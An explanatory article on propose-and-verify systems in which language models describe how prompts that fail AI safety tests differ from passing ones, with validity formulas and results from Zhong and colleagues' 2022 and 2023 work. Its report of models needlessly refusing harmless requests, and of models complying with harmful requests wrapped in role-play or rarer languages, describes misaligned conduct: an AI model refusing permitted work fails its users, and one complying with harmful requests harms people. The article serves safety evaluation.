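# Using language models to describe what distinguishes failing from passing safety prompts

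## What does it mean to describe how failing prompts differ from passing ones?

A safety test gives a language model many prompts and records its responses. A prompt fails if the response breaks the rule being tested, and otherwise passes. Describing how failing prompts differ from passing ones means finding properties, stated in ordinary language, that are more common among the failing prompts. People can do this by reading the prompts. Since 2022, researchers have also built systems that do much of the reading. In these systems, a language model reads samples from two groups of text and proposes descriptions of how they differ, and a second step checks each description on more texts.

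Reading the results is no longer enough, because the tests are large. The safety suite in *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, combines 3,867 base prompts with 7,300 attack variants, for a total of 11,167 cases per model. If a model failed a tenth of them, someone would have more than 1,100 failures to explain. The suite sorts its prompts into seven risk categories, so a developer can see which category had the worst results. But the designers fixed those categories before any model had answered. If failures vary with the language of the request or the format the user wants for the answer, a breakdown by risk category will not show it.

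### Failing and passing prompts

The model under test is called the target model. A judge, usually another language model but sometimes a person, reads each of its responses and labels it a failure or a pass. A prompt is failing if the target model broke the rule when responding to it, and passing if the model kept the rule. In the *Thomson* suite, one model grades each response once. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a test of national-security risks in English and Korean, uses the majority vote of three models.

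The labels "failing" and "passing" apply to a prompt paired with a particular target model, since a prompt that makes one model fail may not affect another. They are also somewhat noisy because judges make mistakes and some prompts draw a bad response only once in many tries, as *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) points out.

A model can fail a safety prompt by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. *AfriGuard* (2026), which deals with safety in African languages, counts a response as safe if it helps with a harmless request, or if it clearly refuses or redirects a harmful one. Lee and colleagues measure both kinds of failure by pairing each of their 1,235 harmful prompts with a harmless prompt that has similar keywords and is written to be close to the threshold of harm. The Korean model Solar Open did well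 on the harmful prompts but refused about 19 percent of the harmless ones, the highest rate of any model in the study.

The two kinds of failure need separate comparisons. Harmful requests that the model answered should be compared with harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests it refused with harmless requests it answered. If an analyst pools all the prompts, even a simple description like "asks for something harmful" will be true of one kind of failure and false of the other.

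### Why failures follow patterns

Describing how failing prompts differ from passing ones makes sense only if the failures have something in common, and there is good reason to expect that they do. Safety training uses examples of harmful requests paired with the behaviour developers want. No set of examples covers every kind of request, and the prompts a model receives later differ from those it trained on, a difference called distribution shift.

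Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, compared how often models fail on types of harm that are rare in their training data and on types that are well covered. They trained three open models of eight to nine billion parameters, in versions without their built-in safeguards, on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They sorted the training prompts and the prompts of three public safety tests by type of harm. The types that each made up less than 5 percent of the training prompts together made up 14 percent of the training set but 39 percent of the test prompts. After standard training, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7 percent of the test prompts of these rare types, compared with 16.5 percent for the well-covered types. The rare types may also be harder, so thin coverage may not explain the whole gap.

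Prompts differ in wording and layout as well as topic, and these differences can determine how a model behaves even when nobody intended them to. Developers assemble training data from separate blocks, each meant to teach one behaviour, but a block can also contain accidental patterns that the model may learn. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found models that reject true facts when the question comes in a particular format.

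Needless refusal arises in a similar way. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to remove the harm from harmful training prompts while keeping everything else. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for ways to open one legally and retrieve them. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 refused 3.6 percent of these cleaned-up requests. After training that put a fifth of the weight on refusing harmful requests and the rest on answering ordinary ones, it refused 71.4 percent. Rewording the requests to remove specific details lowered this to 45.4 percent. The model had learned to associate refusal with the harmless parts of its training examples, and it was more likely to refuse new requests that more closely resembled those examples.

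Language is probably the best-known case, but "the request is in a rare language" is now a poor description of what goes wrong for many models. The description seems natural because most safety training uses English and other languages with plenty of text. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier work in which such training cut harmful output by about 45 percent in those languages but only 20 percent in rarer ones. Lee and colleagues repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models, collecting 81,900 responses in ten languages. Overall, 24.5 percent of responses were unsafe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, against 22.2 percent in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference small enough to be chance. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the unsafe rate was lower in the rare languages by a fraction of a percentage point. For the small model Llama 3.1-8B, it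 was 17.4 points higher in the rare languages.

Their work on Korean shows that the direction of the difference can change even for a single language. In the main experiments, which wrapped harmful requests in role-play and other tricks, nearly all of the 14 models gave less harmful responses in Korean than in English. In a follow-up test that made the same requests in plain words, five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but five open models complied more often, by 6.0 points. So a description that fits one model's failures may be useless or backwards for another, and an analyst has to work out a new one from each model's own results.

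A description of how failing prompts differ from passing ones also covers prompts that nobody has written yet, whereas a list of failures covers only the prompts on it, which users will rarely type again word for word. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for what it calls categories, which are descriptions of large sets of possible prompts. One of its categories is "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." This joins a language and a topic, and the combination can matter more than either part. Once developers have such a category, they can aim new training data at it, or build a classifier that flags matching requests while the model is in use. Because a description predicts which new prompts will fail, developers can also test it and may find that it is false, which they can't do with a list of past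 failures.

### Predicates and validity

To be checkable, a description needs to be a predicate, meaning that it is true or false of a single prompt, such as "asks for the answer as a table". "The failures are more varied than the passes" is not a predicate because it describes a group of prompts. A predicate can concern meaning as well as wording, so "mentions family" is true of a prompt about somebody's daughter even if the word "family" never appears.

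The task is then as follows. Let F be the set of failing prompts and P the set of passing prompts. Find predicates h for which the validity V(h) is high, where

V(h) = (share of F on which h is true) − (share of P on which h is true).

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, define validity in this way for any two collections of text. To allow for doubtful cases, they ask three people how certain they are that h is true of each text, average their answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and take the difference between the two collections' averages. Validity ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that h is true of every failure and no pass, 0 means that it is equally common in both groups, and a negative value means that it describes the passes better than the failures.

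In an invented test of 1,000 harmful requests, the target model answers 50 and refuses 950. Of the 50 failing prompts, 30 ask for the answer as a table, and so do 95 of the 950 passing prompts. The shares are 60 percent and 10 percent, so the validity of "asks for the answer as a table" is 0.5. The predicate fits about three times as many passes as failures, so an analyst who compared counts might discard it. Comparing shares corrects for the scarcity of failures. Even with a validity of 0.5, most prompts that fit the predicate pass, since the model refuses 95 of the 125 requests for a table. But the risk is higher for these requests, because the model answers 24 percent of them and only about 2 percent of the others.

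Suppose that the analyst reads only the 50 failures. Their most striking feature will be that they all ask about something dangerous. That doesn't explain why they failed, because the 950 prompts that the model refused also ask about something dangerous. The predicate has a share of 100 percent in both groups, so its validity is zero. Without the passing prompts, the analyst can't tell which shared features are specific to the failures and which are common to the whole test.

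The choice of passing prompts matters for the same reason. If the analyst had compared the 50 failures with ordinary requests for recipes and travel advice, the description "asks about something dangerous" would have scored close to 1, and the developers would have learned only what they already knew when they wrote the test. The more closely the two groups match, the more developers can learn about the target model from any difference that remains.

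Safety researchers also measure coverage (the share of all failures that a predicate describes) and the error ratio (failures divided by passes among the prompts that fit it), because a predicate can have low validity even when every prompt it fits is a failure. For example, a predicate that fits 2 of the 50 failures and no passes has a validity of only 0.04.

### Proposing and verifying

The formula measures how good a predicate is, but it doesn't help an analyst think of one, and there are endless possibilities. The systems therefore use a proposer and a verifier. The proposer is a language model that reads samples from both groups and writes candidate predicates. The verifier then decides whether each predicate is true of each prompt, one pair at a time, and the system combines these answers to estimate the predicate's validity.

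*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) first framed the task this way, with a proposer that saw five texts from each group. Proposers can now read far more, but they still see only a sample, and small samples easily mislead. Suppose that some property is true of 30 percent of the prompts in both groups, and so is unrelated to failure. The chance that it turns up in at least four of five sampled failures and in at most one of five sampled passes is about 1.6 percent. But a proposer can pick out any property, and among 200 such irrelevant ones, about three would show this pattern in any given sample and could plausibly be described as a difference between the groups. The 2022 proposer also made a cruder error, sometimes presenting a detail of one text as a description of the group.

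Verifying a difference is much easier than proposing one. A model can answer yes or no to whether a prompt asks for a table without seeing the other 999 prompts, and it can repeat this check thousands of times. The proposer should suggest ideas freely, including odd ones, which does little harm as long as the verifier is strict.

The verifier's check alone more than tripled the number of correct answers in a 2023 test by Zhong and colleagues. The test used synthetic collections of text, unrelated to safety, with a known difference between them, and the researchers told the system what sort of difference to look for. With GPT-4 as the proposer, a candidate picked at random named the right difference 8 percent of the time, while the candidate with the best verifier score did so 27 percent of the time. Both figures are low, and the models are old.

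The check should measure validity on held-out prompts, which are set aside beforehand so that the proposer never reads them. A proposer writes its sentences to fit the samples it is given, so a good fit on those samples is no evidence that the sentences are valid.

Many proposed descriptions fail the held-out check. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used the same two steps to describe how a model's responses differ from those of an altered copy, so their figures are not about failing and passing safety prompts. When the alteration was an edit to the model's learned facts, about 41 of 135 proposed descriptions passed the check on one set of prompts. When the copy had been retrained on worked reasoning, about 25 of 50 passed on another set. A description can fail even if the proposer read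 the responses well, because the pipeline requires one for every group of related prompts, whether or not the two models behave differently there. When the researchers planted a strong difference, nearly all the descriptions passed.

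## How does the original propose-and-verify pipeline work?

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues built the first system that split the work between a proposer and a verifier, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as the proposer. Its models are outdated, but later systems keep its structure. Pope and colleagues, for example, still show their proposer only a small sample, typically 20 pairs of responses. In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues applied the design to sets of images.

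The 2022 system takes any two groups of texts as input. It was tested on tweets, film reviews, news and text messages, but not on safety tests. For a safety test, group 1 would hold the failing prompts and group 0 the passing ones.

### Comparing texts in pairs

Instead of predicates about single prompts, the 2022 system uses descriptions that compare two texts. A description s, such as "is longer", defines a hypothesis h:

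h(x1, x0) = 1 if people consider x1 more s than x0, and 0 otherwise.

Here x1 comes from group 1 and x0 from group 0, and "people" means the majority of several crowdworkers. Comparison suits properties that come in degrees, such as length, because crowdworkers can see which of two prompts is longer without deciding how many words make a prompt long.

The system looks for hypotheses with high classification accuracy, or CA:

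CA(h) = the average of h(x1, x0) over random pairs, one text from each group.

CA is how often a person would correctly identify the group 1 text in such a pair, once shuffled, by always picking the text that is "more s".

For a property that a prompt either has or lacks, CA carries the same information as validity, as long as a tie counts as half right. Let the property be true of a share p of failing prompts and a share q of passing ones. In a random pair, only the failing prompt has the property with probability p(1 − q), and then the guess is right. If both prompts have it or neither does, the guess is right half the time. Adding these together gives

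CA = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q) = (1 + V)/2,

where V is the validity. In the invented test from the previous section, "asks for the answer as a table" had a validity of 0.5, which gives a CA of 0.75. A useless description has a CA of 0.5.

### How the proposer works

The proposer's prompt contained five texts from each group because GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", which GPT-3 completed. A completion such as "is more positive" became a candidate description.

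Without constraints, GPT-3 tended to write too much. A typical completion was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". The verifier would have to check two claims at once, and the second is about a whole group, while the verifier receives only individual texts. The researchers therefore blocked words such as "group" and ended each completion at the first comma or full stop, which left a single claim about one kind of text.

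The groups also overlap. Even the best description won't fit every text in group 1, so a handful of random texts may not show the difference. In the invented test, 60 percent of the failures ask for a table, but five failures chosen at random would all ask for one only about 8 percent of the time. To find clearer examples, Zhong and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model, to predict which group each text came from. They then made three pools of texts: the 5 percent it classified most confidently, the top 20 percent, and all of them. They drew ten random sets of samples from each pool, and GPT-3 completed the prompt twice for each set, giving 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidates.

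The classifier can find texts that show the difference clearly, although it can't describe the difference. This requires a lot of data. With 50 failing prompts, the top 5 percent would be two or three, too few to fill the five places. The classifier may also rely on one obvious feature. The texts it classifies most confidently will then all show that feature, and the proposer may miss subtler ones. The pool of all texts partly protects against this.

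### How the verifier works

The verifier was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). It read one text from each group, labelled A and B, and answered a question such as whether A is more positive than B. Write Q(s, x1, x0) = 1 if it said yes with x1 in the first position, and 0 if it said no. The system then swapped the texts, asked again, and combined the two answers:

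score = ½[Q(s, x1, x0) − Q(s, x0, x1) + 1].

The score is 1 if the verifier answers yes and then no, 0 if it answers no and then yes, and ½ if it gives the same answer both times. The swap matters because a model may lean towards "yes" whatever it reads. Without the swap, a description that always drew a "yes" would get a perfect score instead of ½, the same as guessing.

The system estimated each candidate's CA by averaging this score over 400 random pairs, which takes 48,000 questions for 60 candidates. The standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a good description from a useless one, but often too large to rank two good ones.

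Zhong and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with groups of coloured shapes. From a few samples, the proposer suggests that group 1 "contains more red" and contains more triangles. In the full groups, red appears in 99 percent of group 1 and 5 percent of group 0, while triangles appear in 55 and 45 percent. By the formula above, the descriptions have CAs of 0.97 and 0.55.

Finally, the system returned the five candidates with the highest scores, however low, so it would have reported five differences even between two random halves of the same set of prompts. To address this, Pope and colleagues test every proposed description for statistical significance and correct for the number of tests, so that no more than about 5 percent of the findings they report should be false.

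The 2022 system also drew its 400 pairs from the same groups that the proposer had sampled, without setting any texts aside. This overlap hardly matters with thousands of texts, but it would matter with 50 failing prompts, because ten random sets of five would together include about two-thirds of them. The goal-driven successor by Zhong and colleagues (2023) reserves half of each group for a final evaluation.

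### Training both models for the task

GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and UnifiedQA to answer general questions. Neither was trained to find or check differences between groups, and no suitable training data existed, so Zhong and colleagues created some in three stages.

They started with ten descriptions of their own. They showed GPT-3 five at a time, asked it to continue the list, and kept each new description until they had 302. Some were trivial, such as having the word "yay" at the end of the sentence, and others were more substantive, such as "supports universal healthcare". They removed comparisons, changing "loves school more" to "loves school", which made the later steps easier.

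GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each description. Without constraints, it would often just repeat the description's words. "I love school" fits "loves school", for example, but teaches a model little beyond matching words. The researchers therefore banned the obvious words for each description, to get texts more like "My advisor is really helpful and I learned a lot." For texts that did not fit a description, they mostly used texts written for other descriptions. This works for a narrow description like "talks about microwaves", which few other texts would fit, but many would fit a broad one like "uses past tense". For broad descriptions, the researchers wrote an opposite, such as "uses future tense", and used texts written to fit that instead.

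In the last stage, three crowdworkers checked whether each text fitted its description, and their majority vote decided. If fewer than five texts remained for a description, the researchers wrote more. In the end, each of the 302 descriptions had at least five texts that fitted and five that did not.

The proposer trained on these sets of ten texts, with the description as the correct answer. The verifier trained on 30 pairs for each description. To keep the verifier from becoming too specialised, the researchers averaged its new parameters with those of the original UnifiedQA.

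In the proposer's training examples, the description fits every text in one group and almost none in the other, so its validity is close to 1. Real groups of texts, such as failing and passing prompts, will seldom separate so cleanly. Selecting the texts on which the RoBERTa classifier is confident probably helps, since it makes real samples more like the training examples.

### How much each part contributed

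Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy on 54 pairs of groups with a known difference, taken from a collection of classification datasets in *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning* (Zhong, Lee and colleagues, 2021). Each dataset sorts texts by some property, such as whether an article is about sports, whether a tweet opposes feminism or whether a sentence is grammatical. Three of the 2021 paper's authors wrote descriptions of these properties as questions, such as "Does the tweet contain irony?", and at least one other author proofread each description. Each of the 54 tasks has an average of 2.2 descriptions. None of the tasks compares prompts on which a model failed a safety test with prompts on which it passed, so the results below are not about safety data.

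The researchers first tried an automatic measure of similarity between the system's descriptions and the human ones. It put the best and worst versions of the system at 0.930 and 0.899, too close together to mean much. They then rated 1,350 descriptions by hand, without knowing which version had produced each one:

- A: mostly the same meaning as a human description.
- B: close but different, as "is about sports team" is to "is about sports".
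- C: a different meaning but a strong correlation, as with "people need shelter" and "there is an earthquake".
- D: unrelated.

For each task, they kept the best rating among a version's five descriptions, and the table shows how many tasks got each rating. The next-to-last column counts tasks rated A or B. The last column also counts these, but uses only the description that the system ranked first.

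| Version | A | B | C | D | A or B, best of five | A or B, first only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small proposer alone | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 4 (7%) | 3 (6%) |
| With the verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 17 (31%) | 11 (20%) |
| With the proposer also fine-tuned | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 33 (61%) | 24 (44%) |
| With a larger fine-tuned proposer | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 41 (76%) | 32 (59%) |

The verifier added 13 tasks, fine-tuning the proposer added 16, and a larger proposer added 8. By the researchers' tests, gaps this large would each arise less than 1 percent of the time if neighbouring versions were equally good. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because many of the tasks are related. For example, supporting and opposing feminism are separate tasks, and several tasks concern people who need water, food or shelter after a disaster.

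The contributions also depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. The verifier in the second row was already fine-tuned, so its 13 tasks include some benefit from the new training data. The researchers did not systematically test how much the verifier still helps once the proposer is fine-tuned, but they noticed that the fine-tuned proposer sometimes wrote something unrelated, repeated a description from its training data, or focused on a single text. For example, it once suggested that the word "turned" showed that the weather had changed. The verifier helped remove such suggestions.

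Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from the proposer describing the texts it was given, rather than from learning a list of 302 common answers. The researchers tested this with a proposer that could only pick from that list. It got an A or B on 10 tasks, compared with 33 for the smaller fine-tuned proposer.

The two proposers were versions of GPT-3 called Curie and Davinci. The 2022 paper gives their sizes as 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, but benchmark scores collected by the research group EleutherAI suggest that Curie has about 6.7 billion. The difference in size between the two proposers may therefore be larger than the paper reports.

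The headline figure of 76 percent overstates how well the pipeline would work in practice, because someone who already knew the right answer picked the best of five descriptions. An analyst trying to explain new failures wouldn't have that answer. The first-ranked description got an A or B on 59 percent of tasks, and an A on only 13 of the 54, or 24 percent. Considering the top two descriptions doubled the number of A ratings to 26. The verifier often ranked the right description near the top but below a looser one, so the whole list is worth reading.

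The verifier's accuracy was also well below 100 percent when the researchers gave it the human descriptions and asked it to separate the two groups. Fine-tuning the verifier and using a larger model both improved its accuracy.

### What counts as correct

A rating of A means that the system agreed with the people who described the dataset, and those people can be wrong. The clearest example is SUBJ, a dataset researchers had used to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "subjective" sentences as quotes from film reviews and the "objective" ones as plot summaries, and both descriptions got a D.

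The system was right, because Pang and Lee (2004), in *A Sentimental Education*, built the dataset from 5,000 snippets of Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 5,000 sentences from Internet Movie Database plot summaries. They wanted to remove plot description from film reviews before judging whether the reviews were favourable, and the two sources were a sensible stand-in for that purpose. Later researchers, including the team behind the 2021 collection, took the label literally. Two of the best version's six D ratings come from this dataset, and counting them as correct would raise that version's score from 41 tasks to 43, or 80 percent.

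The other D ratings include real mistakes. For example, the system's best description of questions that ask about an entity was that they contain a word that rhymes with "tree".

The C ratings are a bigger problem for using such a system on safety failures. The system described tweets opposing environmentalists as "a denial of climate change science", a different property that many of the same tweets share. Such a description can get a high score from the verifier because it does separate the groups. Developers who acted on it would be working on the wrong property, and they would not know this without a human label to compare it with.

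Zhong and colleagues also ran a small test that did not depend on human labels. They sorted 9,992 sentences into 64 clusters of similar sentences and picked ten at random. One of the researchers read 20 sentences from each and wrote a description, then chose the best of the system's five suggestions. Crowdworkers judged how well each description separated the cluster from the rest. The system's descriptions had an average CA of 0.80 and the researcher's 0.77. The test covered only ten clusters and a person chose among the system's suggestions, so the two were about equally good. The researcher had also read only a small sample of each cluster, a limitation the system was meant to improve on.

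CA also depends on crowdworkers' opinions, which define whether one text is "more s" than another. People with different backgrounds disagree about what is offensive, for instance, so a description that uses the word "offensive" may score differently with different crowdworkers. A description such as "asks for the answer as a table" leaves less room for disagreement.

### What it found in real datasets

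The system also found shortcuts, which are unintended patterns that a model can use to get the right answer for the wrong reason. One was in MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers gave the system only the second sentences, and it reported that those from contradictions more often contain "a negative statement".

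In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) had already traced this shortcut to the crowdworkers who wrote the sentences, many of whom made a contradiction by adding a word like "no" or "never". A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence chose the right label for about 53 percent of MNLI pairs, while always choosing the most common label would have been right for 35 percent. They found the pattern by counting words, but each of the five most distinctive words appeared in less than 8 percent of the contradictions. A description in ordinary language can cover all these words with one property. Such a description would also help with failing prompts if users can express the same risky request in many ways.

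In a popular dataset of spam text messages, the system reported that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". To see whether this affected a model trained on the data, the researchers took a classifier with 99 percent accuracy on similar messages and gave it ten of their own messages about research, each with a link. It labelled all ten as spam, and none after they removed the links. Ten messages is a small test, but the researchers changed only the links, so the result shows that this classifier relied on them, even in messages from outside the dataset.

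In the spam example, the verifier was also less reliable at spotting a hyperlink than a simple rule would be. The researchers credited the results mainly to the proposer, which was 16 times larger than the verifier. Code is the better verifier for predicates that a few lines can check, such as those about links or word counts.

The system could also describe how one dataset differs from another, which helps when a model is used on texts unlike its training data. For SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI but built from image captions, it produced the description "describes a picture". The 2022 system was limited to differences that fit in one short sentence, as this one does. Its designers left combinations of several properties to future work, so it was poorly suited to failures that depend on both language and topic, such as those on the Chinese questions about family roles that Rahn and colleagues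 found.

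## What changes when the proposer is told the goal?

Two large groups of texts differ in many ways, most of which are of no use to the person comparing them. Suppose the prompts a model failed are longer than the others, more often in French, more often about chemistry, and more often copied from one public collection of attacks. All four descriptions could have high validity. A developer choosing new training data would want to know about the language and the topic, while someone checking the test for flaws might care only about the collection. The 2022 system could not take the user's goal into account because its proposer saw only the texts.

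In 2023, Zhong and colleagues also gave the proposer a statement of what the user wants to know, and named this task D5. The models they used are long outdated, but they measured the effect of the goal separately from the effect of the verifier.

### What a goal looks like

Goals in D5 follow a template. It covers what the dataset is, where each group came from, who is asking, and what kind of difference that person wants to understand. For the invented test from the earlier sections, in which a model answered 50 of 1,000 harmful requests, a goal could read:

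> The dataset contains harmful requests written to test a chat model. Group A contains the requests the model answered, and Group B contains the ones it refused. I am an engineer choosing examples for the model's next round of safety training. I want to understand how the requested form of answer differs between the groups.

This goal rules out some descriptions that are true but trivial. "Gets a harmful answer from the model" has a validity of 1, because that is how the engineer sorted the prompts. The 2023 paper gives the example of comparing high-scoring and low-scoring essays, where "achieves higher scores" is perfectly valid but explains nothing about writing. The goal also rules out real differences that are irrelevant to the engineer's question, such as "asks about explosives".

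Zhong and colleagues therefore judge a description by its relevance as well as its validity. A person or a language model rates relevance as 2 (relevant), 1 (indirectly relevant) or 0 (irrelevant). For the goal above, "asks for the answer as a table" would get a 2. "Contains the word 'column'" would get a 1, since the word suggests the format without naming it, and "asks about explosives" would get a 0 however valid it was. If the engineer had asked about topics instead, the description about tables would get a 0 and the one about explosives would get a 2.

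### From the goal to a list of discoveries

The proposer's prompt contains the goal and up to 25 texts from each group, five times as many as in 2022. A classifier again picks out texts that are typical of their group. The researchers also chose the texts so that no single word in the prompt was much more common in one group's texts than in the other's. Otherwise the proposer might report that word, which a program could find by counting. The system repeats this with new samples, about ten times per problem, until it has 60 hypotheses.

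Each hypothesis is a predicate about a single text, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia", whereas the 2022 system used comparisons between two texts. So the verifier can rate each text once instead of pairing it with others and swapping the order. Proposers still tend to write comparisons, so a grammar tool looks for words like "more", and GPT-3 rewrites the hypotheses that contain them. For example, "is more likely to include slang" becomes "includes slang".

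Some faulty predicates get past this step. When comparing reviews of two airlines, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". This predicate can only be true of reviews of American Airlines, so it would separate the groups even if the staff of both airlines were equally rude.

The verifier is Flan-T5, an open model from Google, in its 11-billion-parameter version. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 3,138 pairs of a predicate and a text, which crowdworkers had rated for how certainly the predicate was true of the text. They report alongside their code that fine-tuning raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and human ones from 0.66 to 0.77 on similar pairs, which do not come from safety tests. A 700-million-parameter version reached 0.75. More recent systems can do without this training. The toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings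 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) prompts a language model to judge each text and to answer "no" if it is unsure.

The system estimates each predicate's validity from the verifier's ratings. It then applies a t-test, which gives the probability (p) of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were the same, and discards any hypothesis with p above 0.001. If 60 hypotheses had nothing to do with the groups, at least one would pass this cut-off in only about 6 percent of runs. The system then swaps the groups and starts again. In a safety test, the second run would describe what is typical of the prompts the model handled well.

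The fewer texts there are, the larger the difference between groups a predicate needs to pass the cut-off. The groups in the researchers' collection of real problems have about 17,000 texts on average, and the system uses half of them. At that size, a predicate that is true of roughly a tenth of the texts needs a difference of only about 1.5 percentage points. With 25 failing prompts, half of those in the invented test, it would need 20 or 30 points, so only strong patterns would pass in small safety tests.

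### Accuracy on problems with known answers

To measure accuracy, the researchers built SynD5, a set of 300 problems with known answers, from texts written by GPT-4 and Claude. The texts are not safety prompts, and they vary in topic, genre and language. In each problem, the two groups of texts differ in two of these respects. The goal specifies one, and the other is a distractor. For example, group A might be mostly about sports and entirely in English, and group B mostly about art and entirely in French, while the goal is to find a difference in topic. The distractor always separates the groups completely, but the right answer fits 60, 80 or 100 percent of group A. A system that ignores the goal will therefore tend to report the distractor, which in this example is language.

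In the versions of the system without a goal, the prompt only asked how the groups differ. Each version gave one answer per problem, which was the highest-scoring hypothesis if it used the verifier and a random hypothesis otherwise. Claude v1.3 then judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

| Proposer | Goal and verifier | Verifier only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
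| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 27% | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Flan-T5 | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

The goal and the verifier helped much more together than separately. For GPT-4, the goal alone added 3 points and the verifier alone added 10, but both together added 22. This is likely because the verifier measures only validity. The distractor has perfect validity, so if any hypothesis describes the distractor, it will probably get the top score. The goal keeps most such hypotheses off the list, but without the verifier the system picks from the list at random.

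The pipeline doesn't check whether hypotheses are relevant to the goal after the proposer writes them, so an irrelevant one can still rank first. A second model could rate each hypothesis for relevance to the goal before the system ranks them.

An accuracy of 27 percent is low, but the marking was strict. Many of the topics were narrow, such as a sports team recruiting athletes, and an answer like "is about sports" counted as wrong. When the researchers also accepted similar answers, GPT-4 was right 53 percent of the time with the goal and the verifier, and 43 percent with the verifier alone. Without the verifier, the goal made no difference on this looser measure, and GPT-4 was right 24 percent of the time either way.

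The groups in SynD5 are also tiny, with ten texts each, so the results are weak evidence about finding a faint pattern among thousands of prompts. The researchers built a second dataset from New York Times articles that differ in topic and location. With both the goal and the verifier, gpt-3.5-turbo reached 61 percent accuracy on this dataset and GPT-4 reached 55 percent. Removing either the goal or the verifier cut accuracy to between 22 and 28 percent. The topics were broad, such as politics and the arts, which probably made an exact match easier.

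Older word-counting methods cannot use a goal. When the researchers applied one to English and German texts that also differed in topic, it listed words like "the" and "die" (a German word for "the"), because these separated the groups best.

A goal can also make the proposer miss an important difference. In SynD5 the distractor is wrong by construction, but in a real safety test "is in French" may be the most important thing to learn about a model, and an engineer who asked only about topics would be less likely to find it. In 2023 each problem cost about $2.40 for the proposer and took two hours of computing for the verifier, so an analyst can afford several runs with different goals and one with no goal.

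### Relevance on real problems

To cover real problems, which rarely have a known answer, the researchers spent nine months assembling OpenD5, a collection of 675 from business, the social sciences, the humanities, health and machine learning. One problem compares reviews by first-class and economy passengers, and another compares lies with honest statements in the board game Diplomacy.

They took 100 of these problems and, for each, sampled two hypotheses from text-davinci-003 with the goal and two without it. Three of them rated all 400 without knowing which had been generated with the goal. With the goal, 79 percent of the hypotheses were fully relevant and 12 percent irrelevant. Without it, 52 percent were fully relevant and 32 percent irrelevant. About half may have been relevant even without the goal because the main difference between two groups is often the one people ask about.

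The researchers who rated the hypotheses agreed only moderately, but each of them gave higher ratings on average when the proposer was told the goal. Crowdworkers and three language models did too, though the difference was smaller. The crowdworkers' average rating was 1.56 with the goal and 1.44 without, compared with 1.68 and 1.20 for the researchers. The two groups' ratings were almost uncorrelated. The researchers had also written the goals, mostly by guessing what experts in each field would want to know, so the ratings don't show that real users would find the hypotheses relevant.

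### Do newer models follow a goal better?

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) came close to testing this. It compared two groups of summaries of bills from the US Congress. The groups differed within six topics, but only the differences within three social-policy topics counted as correct. The proposer, GPT-4.1, read 100 summaries from each group. In one version of the prompt, labels marked which summaries belonged to the three topics.

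The labels helped little. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely the set of texts it fit matched the set that fit the true description. When all the topics were equally common, the average score was 0.41 with labels and 0.33 without. When the three topics made up only a fifth of one group, it was 0.08 with labels and 0.09 without. Neither more summaries nor a newer proposer, GPT-5.4, improved the results consistently.

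Using the labels in a calculation over all the texts did help. This method compares the groups within each topic, gives rare topics extra weight, and selects the features that best tell the groups apart. A language model then describes these features. In the hardest case, the method scored 0.53 with the labels and 0.23 without them.

This is weaker evidence against telling the proposer the goal than it might seem. The prompt asked for patterns that were strong either overall or within a topic, not for the model to ignore other topics. The prompted versions also had no verifier, and in SynD5 the goal did little without one. The experiment does show that pointing out the important prompts to a proposer does not replace counting across the whole dataset. An analyst who mainly cares about failures in a rare language, for example, would do better to compare failing and passing prompts within that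 language.

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini, on invented data such as college applications that are accepted or rejected according to hidden rules. The best model recovered 93.8 percent of the rules in the simplest cases. The best result fell to 38.8 percent as the task became harder, with irrelevant details, wrong labels and rules that combine several properties. Safety tests have all three of these difficulties, since judges make mistakes and failures can depend on language and topic together, but none of the data concerned safety.

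### Were the discoveries true?

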